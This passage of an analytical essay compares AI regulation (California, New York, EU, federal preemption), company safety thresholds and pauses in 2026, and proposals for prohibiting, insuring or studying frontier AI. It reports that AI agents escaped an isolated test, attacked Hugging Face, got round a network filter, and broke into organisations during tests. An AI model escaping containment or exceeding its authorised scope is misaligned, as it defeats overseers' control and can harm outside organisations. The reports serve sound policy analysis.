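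Even this allowed release by default. A developer needed no licence, and a company that judged its own model safe could release it. The state's attorney general could then sue, even before anyone was harmed if there was an imminent threat to public safety, but would have had to prove that the company had broken the law.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether anyone would use a model in a risky setting, and he would not accept a law without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Under path uncertainty, evidence about where a technology is heading is the hardest kind to get. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their work led to the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, which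 influenced the state's next law.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to disclose how they manage risks but not to prove that their models are safe. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

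A developer breaks SB 53 if it fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes false statements about its models' risks, or doesn't follow its own framework. It can release a dangerous model without breaking the law if it has described the model honestly and its framework allows the release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework.

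Because SB 53 punishes a company for departing from its framework, a careful lawyer would advise the company to promise no more in it than the law requires. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework alongside its existing safety policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". That may be harsh, since a legal filing and an internal policy serve different purposes, but the state can enforce only the filing.

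As introduced in 2025, SB 813, another California bill, would let state-approved private organisations certify AI models. A certificate would help the developer defend itself if someone sued over an injury, but developers could still release models without one. In an ordinary negligence suit, the victim already has to prove that the company was careless, and a certificate would make this harder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in a passage quoted by thezvi that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability.

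New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the bill would have forbidden releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace the ban with duties modelled on SB 53. This was the second time in fifteen months that a governor had kept such a ban from taking effect. The final version takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and sets a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeated violations.

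### Whether federal law overrides the states

Congress could still displace these laws, but as of 2 December 2026 it had passed no comprehensive AI legislation (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. President Trump then sought a similar result without Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), his executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

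In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Neither the order nor the proposed statement is a statute, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act can still take effect on schedule.

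Federal pressure has nonetheless affected state legislation. A Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its act with a milder one before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original.

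The leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, originally barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it so that it overrides only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes. Under such a federal "floor", a national 15-day deadline for incident reports would leave New York's 72-hour deadline in place, and other states, such as Illinois with its SB 315, could also require more. But some state laws would be hard to compare with the federal one. A state might require faster reports about fewer kinds of incident, and somebody would have to decide whether its law was stronger or weaker.

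Other House proposals would freeze state AI laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," the Utah bill's author told the panel that Keith covered. If new hazards appeared during a freeze and Congress did nothing, the permissive default would apply because nobody else could change it.

### Duties and promises in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer may argue that its model doesn't, but the presumption stands unless the European Commission accepts the argument. On this point the developer does bear the burden of proof, though only to escape the extra duties.

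Developers of these models must test them (including by attacking them), reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, so a European fine could be hundreds of times larger than a Californian one. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

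A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Under its safety chapter, a developer decides in advance how much systemic risk is acceptable and proceeds with a new model only after checking that it stays within that limit. The developer also reports its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. This is the closest current rules come to a restrictive default for frontier models. But the developer sets and applies the limit itself, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model goes on sale.

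| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the developer must show | To whom | If it can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | That it has published a framework and follows it | The public, and the state for incidents | Fine of up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Begins January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | The public and a state office | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
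| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | In force and enforceable | That it has tested the model, reduced risks and secured the model | European Commission | Large fine, and possibly restriction or recall |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | That the risk is within its own limit | Itself first, then the AI Office | It has promised not to proceed |
| White House accord | Voluntary | That it has internal controls | An outside auditor and its own board | No legal penalty |

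The accord in the last row dates from September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes it as a commitment to self-police. The accord gives nobody the power to stop a release if an auditor finds that a company's controls are poor.

### Risk categories and environmental precaution

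The Italian legal scholar Amodio argues in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* that the AI Act is mostly not precautionary, although the EU's legal system made precaution a general principle. Environmental precaution treats uncertainty as a reason to act, whereas the AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal) and matches the duties to the level. Officials must already have a view about how dangerous a system is before they can put it in a category.

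The category usually depends on the intended use. A system that sorts job applications is high-risk, for example, but a spam filter is not. The Act's risk-management duties apply to high-risk systems, and Amodio points out that they don't cover a system that becomes dangerous only because people misuse it. They also focus on "known and reasonably foreseeable risks", which leaves out unforeseen harms like those CFCs caused.

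Parliament had asked for precaution in 2020, but on her reading the only explicitly precautionary part of the Act is its ban on uses with unacceptable risk. Even the ban looks more like ordinary prevention, because legislators knew what was wrong with the practices it covers, such as social scoring by governments and AI that manipulates people into harming themselves. The duties for systemic-risk models are arguably more precautionary, since they apply to a developer once its model passes a certain size, before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous.

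Her contrast is also weaker in practice than in principle. Under the EU's chemicals regulation, an authority usually has to show an unacceptable risk before it can restrict a registered substance. Genetically modified crops are a closer comparison, since the company supplies safety studies and waits for a decision, but no frontier model goes through a similar process.

The EU will require high-risk AI systems to pass a conformity assessment before sale, though it has postponed the start date. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the detailed rules. Once the EU adopts one of their standards, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning the law assumes it has complied. Amodio points out that this shifts the burden of proof to whoever thinks the system is unsafe, and lets the people who write the standard decide how much proof is enough. Industry can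 send more experts to the standards committees than consumer groups or trade unions can. The committees invite wider participation, but she doubts that groups lacking time and money can take part.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Most leading developers also have their own rules. These usually specify a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company must have in place once a model has that ability. Anthropic adopted the first prominent policy of this kind in 2023 and promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

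A threshold can put the burden of proof on either side. A company might add safeguards only if tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, or it might add them unless tests show that the model lacks it. Anthropic took the second approach in May 2025. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for weapons of mass destruction, so it released the model with stricter safeguards rather than delaying it.

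In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning has some merit, because a pause by one careful company may let a less careful one take the lead. But Amodei wrote in November that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic will seldom have a large enough lead to oblige it to pause.

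When GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's top threshold, the company restricted access to some of the model's abilities but still released it. According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classed Astra in September 2026 as its first model with "Critical" hacking ability and began releasing it two days later. It kept the full hacking tools for a small group of testers.

### Safety cases and who judges them

A safety case puts the burden on the developer more firmly than most thresholds do. Dangerous industries already use the method. After an explosion on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit a written argument, with evidence, that they had identified and controlled the main hazards. An operator may not run a platform until the regulator accepts this safety case.

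The difference matters when tests are inconclusive. Suppose the trial with 80 volunteers finds that 4 of the 40 people without the AI model succeed at the task, and 5 of the 40 with it. The increase is 2.5 percentage points, but the true figure could be as high as about 16. Under a threshold that applies only when a test reveals a dangerous ability, the company releases the model as planned. If the company must instead show that the increase is below 10 points, this trial is too small, and it would need about 270 volunteers with similar results.

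Before release, a developer can argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would stop people from using that ability, or that the model won't misbehave on its own. OpenAI's statement of September 2026 puts safety cases before large training runs, when developers mostly can't make the first argument because there is no finished model to test. The case then has to rest on the previous model's results, the security of the computers, and a plan to test during training and stop if something looks wrong. These are claims about containment, and after OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated test in July, outsiders have good reason to ask for more than the company's assurance.

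The offshore regulator can refuse a platform operator's safety case, but nobody outside an AI company has that power over a training run. Inside the company, a safety case may still make a difference, because the staff who want to go ahead have to justify it, rather than the safety team having to show why they shouldn't. But the same executives employ both groups and make the final decision.

Outside evaluators are a partial answer. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access like an employee's, and OpenAI has made the same commitment. thezvi calls the commitment excellent but says the companies haven't given the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that anyone can write requirements for a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't game. Inspectors of offshore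 platforms can compare a safety case with decades of fires and leaks. AI evaluators have far less to compare a company's claims with, so their independence probably matters more.

### The pauses of 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work. In effect, they applied a restrictive default to themselves that no law required.

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. It stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August while it strengthened its controls. That same month, Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. It had recently disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, which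 it discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs.

In September OpenAI paused work again, this time other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Accounts of the trigger differ. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, pointed to an agent that got round a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Later that month it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

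Anthropic's delay in November had no such trigger. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the key passage of Amodei's essay. In it, he wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment (getting a model to act on its makers' intentions and values) for its next generation of models. It therefore postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Some news reports called it a pause in releasing models, but the passage is only about pretraining.

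This pause is the clearest case of precaution among the pauses, because Anthropic acted on a general worry about a model that didn't exist. It also passes the test for a useful pause, since people are working on the problem in the meantime. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, has fixed over 18,000 internal security issues, and has built more restricted computing clusters. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop the next one.

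The condition for resuming is vague. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying he may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". An outsider could check whether engineers had fixed a list of security faults, but it is much harder to check whether a model that nobody has trained will be well aligned. In both cases, Anthropic still judges its own progress.

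It is also unclear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so six weeks would usually use up at least an eighth of the lead. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other news may have moved the price, but investors don't seem to have regarded the delay as a disaster. OpenAI says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A company can accept that disadvantage for a few weeks but is much less likely to accept it for a year if its competitors carry on, which is one reason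 both companies now want common rules.

### Which uncertainty each tool addresses

Tests, audits and published risk reports address missing knowledge about a model that already exists, and they suit the regulator's case well. The EU's rules require the developer to measure how much its model helps untrained people with biology, and SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of any such measurements it has made. Neither requirement gives the regulator much information about the model after next.

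Capability thresholds let a company agree today on what it will do if a future model shows a given ability, but they cover only abilities that people have thought of. A threshold based on computing power avoids that problem but goes out of date. If developers halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. That is well below California's threshold and just above the EU's, though the model would be no less dangerous. SB 53 partly allows for this by requiring a state agency to recommend updated definitions every year and large developers to review their frameworks annually.

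OpenAI has proposed instead using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive threshold. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Developers can measure perplexity during training, before they know what the model can do. But the figure depends on the test text, so companies would have to agree on the same text, and they couldn't tell from it whether a model that predicts chemistry papers well will also help someone make a poison.

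Incident reports can reveal hazards that no threshold anticipated and show how the technology is developing. But California's SB 53 defines a critical incident mainly in terms of catastrophes that legislators had already imagined, so a strange failure that hurt nobody might not qualify, even if it was very informative. The law also gives the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, no power to halt a model.

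## Proposed defaults for frontier AI

The California office that receives incident reports cannot stop a model, and people who want better rules disagree about whether it should have that power. Some want a restrictive default for the most advanced systems. Others would keep the permissive default but add better defences, requirements to produce evidence, insurance, or a government ready to intervene.

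| Proposal | Default | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit until shown safe | Restrictive | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Build resilience | Permissive | A strong case that milder measures would fail |
| Require evidence | Permissive, with duties to test and report | What the reports reveal |
| Compensate | Permissive | Nothing in advance, but victims get paid afterwards |
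| Keep options open | Permissive for now | A clear danger, once the government has prepared |

### Prohibit until shown safe

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories ranging from the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

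This default would restrict only one kind of system, and developers could keep selling today's models. Kyler goes further in *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control* and would apply the Wingspread statement, including its burden of proof, to generative AI in general.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and merely requires adequate safety measures. Its two conditions do distinguish it from a permanent ban, but they are demanding, and if nobody can meet them, the prohibition will be permanent in practice. A drug company knows roughly which trials the FDA expects, whereas the statement doesn't specify who would judge when scientists have reached a consensus. In the latest AI Impacts survey, about half of the researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a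 similar disaster. A consensus on safety seems unlikely while that remains true.

The demand for public support is about more than safety, because people might believe that superintelligence would be safe and still not want machines to replace them. Asking about this is reasonable while a technology's path is open, since the public is then choosing a direction as well as waiting for facts. In the institute's poll, 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. The poll doesn't support the conclusion of Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", because someone who dislikes unregulated development may have no view on a race, or may want a regulated one.

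Bengio says scientists must first work out how to design AI systems that are incapable of harming people. Research might supply that missing knowledge. But such a system is also subject to path uncertainty because nobody has chosen its design, so no test can certify it.

Tegmark usually defends prior approval by comparing AI with other industries. The host of Masters of Scale's *What it means to be raised by AI* credits him with saying that a sandwich is more regulated than AI. That comparison supports having some rules but not prior approval, since a café doesn't need a licence for each new sandwich. The rules for medicines, which he also cites, are closer to a restrictive default. MIT News quotes him recommending that potentially dangerous products be required to get approval from experts at an AI version of the FDA before launch.

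In Semafor's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, the interviewer asked Tegmark whether it would already be too late once there was something to test. Tegmark answered that biosafety laboratories exist for this reason, and that a scientist who wants to experiment on a deadlier form of bird flu needs careful government oversight of the experiment, long before there is any product.

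His answer is that the regulator should approve the experiment rather than the product. She can't certify a model two generations away, but she can inspect the computers that will train it, ask how the company will test it during training, and refuse permission to start. This is a good defense of licensing but a weaker defense of the statement, which requires confidence that the whole undertaking will end well. Containing AI may also be harder than containing a virus, because AI can look for flaws in its containment and a virus can't. OpenAI's agents found a way out of a test that was supposed to be isolated. If people can discover some hazards only by building the system, a ban on building it would also delay the knowledge needed to lift the ban. Supporters of the ban have to hope that research on weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones.

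### Two bills to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need approval before deployment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The bill is stricter than the Statement on Superintelligence because no evidence would lift the ban unless Congress changed the law.

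That month the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Such private members' bills very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government is considering narrower national security measures instead.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the group drafted itself, would ban steps towards superintelligence, so that nobody has to certify a system that has not yet been designed. It lists four "precursor skills", each defined as something the AI system can do without meaningful human direction: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A company would commit an offence if it deliberately trained a system to become materially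 better at one of these, or if it set out to automate AI research. The maximum penalty would be life imprisonment for an individual and, for a company, a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

The draft also shifts part of the burden of proof. In a prosecution for recklessness, the court would presume that a company's work carried a substantial risk of producing superintelligence once one of the listed skills had materially improved. A company accused of deliberate development could not use good intentions as a defense.

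The government would also have to justify the precautions it requires. Before imposing them on developers, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament a "precautionary assessment" that describes the threats, explains how each precaution reduces them, and sets out the evidence that the precautions are adequate and restrict no more than necessary. The Home Secretary would have to review the assessment at least every six months, which is a strong safeguard against keeping rules that are no longer justified. The bans on superintelligence and automated AI research, however, would need no such assessment.

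The proposals also define superintelligence differently. Hardin defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while the text accompanying the statement, as quoted in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to "essentially all" such tasks. A system that beat everyone at 60 percent of tasks would meet the first definition but not the second. ControlAI instead asks whether a system could seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the government, police, armed forces or intelligence services. That is closer to the danger people fear, but harder to measure before a system has caused such damage.

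The British offences would apply only if a substantial part of the work took place in the United Kingdom, though they would also cover people directing it from abroad. A developer could train the same system in another country, so the draft requires the government to seek a worldwide treaty. Without one, a national ban might reduce the country's influence over the technology more than it reduced the danger.

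### Permit, and build resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want to keep the permissive default. They prefer policies that would help even if the extinction risk is negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity. Electric generators were in use for nearly forty years before factories became noticeably more productive, because owners first had to redesign the factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects on society to take decades too, which would give institutions time to adapt. They don't claim to be certain, and they recommend that governments work to reduce uncertainty and rely mainly on resilience against catastrophes.

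The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their account of the economy but not their view of the dangers. He argues that AI is abnormal because its abilities can surprise even its developers, which justifies "extraordinary" rules against selling products that are too dangerous. In their reply of May 2026, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor name three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

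- It restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool criminals misuse.
- It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. The British bill anticipates harm and restricts toolmakers, but Parliament would have to vote for it, so it is less extraordinary than an emergency order with the same content. The argument about responsibility does not apply to cases like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, where no criminal had misused a tool and the developer was directly responsible. The list is therefore a better guide to rules about misuse than to rules about losing control of AI.

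Narayanan and Kapoor also think restrictions on access would fail. Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and rivals can match the leading models within months. To stop AI from spreading, a government would have to control downloadable models, then ordinary online access, and perhaps the movement of researchers.

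Resilience works regardless of who attacks or what tools they use. Programs that automatically find software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone could download them, but defenders used them too and had better access to their own systems. For biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Screening needs improvement. A guest on Masters of Scale said that ordering enough DNA to make the 1918 influenza virus was "pretty trivial" when their research group tried it.

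Suppose an attacker must get through three independent checks, each of which stops half of those who reach it. One attacker in eight succeeds. If AI doubles the number of attackers, improving each check to stop 60 percent would almost exactly cancel the increase, because only 6.4 percent of attackers (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) would get through, about half of one in eight. Several modest improvements can therefore do as much as a large restriction, as long as the checks don't all fail for the same reason.

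The main objection to resilience is that it assumes people can recover from the harm. Checks on DNA orders partly answer this by preventing attacks, but this approach works only for dangers with steps people know how to block. For AI that slips out of human control, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on their expectation that it won't happen, and they consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. They say their account describes the median outcome, so a regulator could accept it and still need a plan for less likely outcomes, including disaster.

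Resilience also takes time and money, while the permissive default applies immediately. If the funding never comes, only the permissive default will be in effect. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are under-defended, and that the American government has been poor at the ordinary policymaking that resilience needs.

### Permit, and require evidence

A government that acts on thin evidence may impose a useless rule, but waiting for strong evidence may mean acting too late. Writers on AI policy call this the evidence dilemma. One response is to let development continue while collecting evidence. A British minister took roughly this position in December 2025, saying that people must take the possibility of superintelligence seriously despite considerable uncertainty, and that the AI Security Institute's role was to build an evidence base (Parallel Parliament,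 *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). But the institute can't demand access to companies' models, as a legal commentary on Mondaq points out, so it depends on their cooperation.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting for evidence can keep evidence from appearing. It criticises calls for "evidence-based" policy, including Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and a 2024 article in which seventeen researchers asked for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal" AI policy. Similar language has delayed regulation before. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

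The existing evidence is also biased, in their view, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Suppose companies run ten tests for some hazard and four find it. If they publish all six tests that found nothing and only one that found the hazard, a regulator will see it in one test out of seven and may conclude that it is rare.

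Some harms are also harder to study than others. A developer can easily train a model to stop insulting a group of people, but subtler prejudice in its choice of words tends to remain. Unprecedented harms have no record to study until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record had helped engineers discount the warnings. Industry also pays for much of the research. Casper and colleagues note that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that their article didn't disclose.

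These biases don't all favour the companies. Benefits, like risks, can be unprecedented and hard to measure, as the delay of the mobile phone showed. The regulator therefore has good reason not to treat a lack of reported harm as proof of either safety or danger.

Casper and colleagues propose separating "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They think ignorance of the risks can be a reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules at once. They list fifteen measures that would produce evidence whatever the risk turns out to be, such as registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments and documented shutdown procedures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine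 of these fully in place, and the United States and Britain had one each.

Unless the law requires companies to document hazards, they have a reason to keep thin records. Lawyers commonly advise engineers not to write hazards down, since an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury. Casper and colleagues want the law to require developers to document dangers, and want courts to compare each company's documents with those of its competitors, so that companies no longer benefit from ignorance.

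They call the costs of registration practically negligible beside the risks of AI. But registration removes only part of those risks, so its costs should be compared with that part alone. Registration is probably still justified, since the paperwork is cheap. The case for independent audits is weaker because they are expensive.

A more serious objection is that evidence alone doesn't determine whether a model should be released. If the tests are inconclusive, the permissive default applies and the developer releases the model. Casper and colleagues answer that the present task is to make informed decisions possible, and that people will still have to make them. That is fair, but it leaves the regulator without a rule for the model she has to decide on now. A company may also choose easy tests, because a thorough search gives it more dangers to document. Comparing the company with its competitors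 helps only if at least one of them has searched properly.

### Permit, and compensate

Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, that regulators are asking for knowledge nobody can have. Risk management worked for older software, which followed rules its programmers had written. Generative AI keeps producing new outputs, and people's reactions to them are also unpredictable. Howell concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns. She wants rules for particular uses and arrangements for redress, such as insurance.

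Her argument is strongest for path uncertainty, where there is nothing yet to test. Tests of a finished model can still be useful, because a trial with volunteers can reveal whether the model helps people make a weapon.

Insurance fails for the largest losses, since nobody would be left to claim or pay after human extinction. It also works less well for smaller catastrophes. If a developer worth $1 trillion takes a 0.1 percent chance of causing $20 trillion of damage, the expected loss to society is $20 billion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 billion, and it has about a twentieth of the incentive it should have to be careful. An insurer with limited capital has the same problem.

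Defenders of insurance can reply that it can also reduce risk before an accident. Insurers may inspect a company, charge more for risky conduct, or refuse cover, as some did with asbestos workers by 1918. If the law required a developer to buy cover and no insurer would sell it, the developer couldn't release the model. Underwriters would then be enforcing a restrictive default in place of the regulator. Mandatory cover would address much larger dangers than voluntary insurance does, but it would sacrifice Howell's aim of not discouraging innovation.

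American law combines insurance with prior approval for nuclear power. Since 1957 it has required the operators of commercial reactors to carry insurance and has limited their liability for an accident. They have always needed a licence from a regulator as well.

### Keep options open

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and spend a lot on the capacity to regulate well later. They assume that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do. They also assume that a technology with important military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that building the capacity for this takes years. The last assumption makes it risky to delay building that capacity, because an unprepared government that suddenly sees a danger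 may regulate harshly and badly.

They reject leaving AI entirely to the market, since even libertarians rarely want private citizens to own nuclear weapons. They also reject strong precaution, which they think would prohibit transformative AI for the foreseeable future. They argue that research would continue in authoritarian countries and that AI might prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic. Under this much uncertainty, they prefer the rough rule that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. Although this describes the past fairly well, it is a poor guide to an unprecedented danger.

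The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is the spending. Because the stakes are so high, they would fund a useful measure even if there were a 95 percent chance that the money would be wasted. This resembles the ruin argument, which they don't accept as a case for restricting AI. Their position is consistent because wasted money is a limited loss, while a mistaken ban might deprive people of a cure or a vaccine.

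Most of Winter and Bullock's measures are inexpensive for companies. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, about five developers would each have sent an email every few months. Winter and Bullock also want governments to hire more experts, protect models from theft and let agencies update legal definitions. SB 1047's threshold of $100 million in training costs, for example, would soon have been out of date, and an agency could have changed it much faster than a legislature. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its advanced R1 system.

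However, keeping options open helps only if governments use them in time. Winter and Bullock want governments to act once it becomes clear that regulation is necessary, but the Collingridge dilemma suggests that control will already be difficult by then. Winter and Bullock also report that Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023, so even an excellent agency might watch a danger grow without any legal power to stop it. Securing a model against theft also won't preserve the government's options if the developer publishes it.

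The proposal's best answer is to write if-then commitments into law, so that restrictions start only when a stated condition occurs. It includes this only as one way to keep rules flexible, but it depends on something like it. The government would also need broader power to respond to unexpected risks.

### What the proposals share

People who disagree about the default still want much of the same information. Narayanan and Kapoor count transparency, audits and legal protection for outside safety researchers among the measures that both sides accept. Casper and colleagues and Winter and Bullock also want incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. ControlAI's draft includes protected channels for whistleblowers, and the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a public record of incidents, according to Mondaq. Insurers would also need incident records to price the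 risk of accidents.

The proposals agree less on how to treat a company that reports. Casper and colleagues want documents that courts can use against careless developers. ControlAI's draft would protect companies that report accidental breaches if they had taken the required precautions. Protection brings in more reports, while liability gives companies a stronger reason to avoid accidents. A regulator could keep both incentives by protecting companies that report promptly, but not from liability for any carelessness the report reveals.

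Whistleblower protections also vary in scope. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if their work involves those risks. Winter and Bullock would protect anyone at a developer who warns a designated agency of a serious danger, even if the company has broken no law. Their example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing a similar model without warning would probably have been legal and might have done great damage. Under a permissive default, many dangerous acts are lawful, so a whistleblower law that covers only offences would not protect people who report those acts.

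### Where one remedy undoes another

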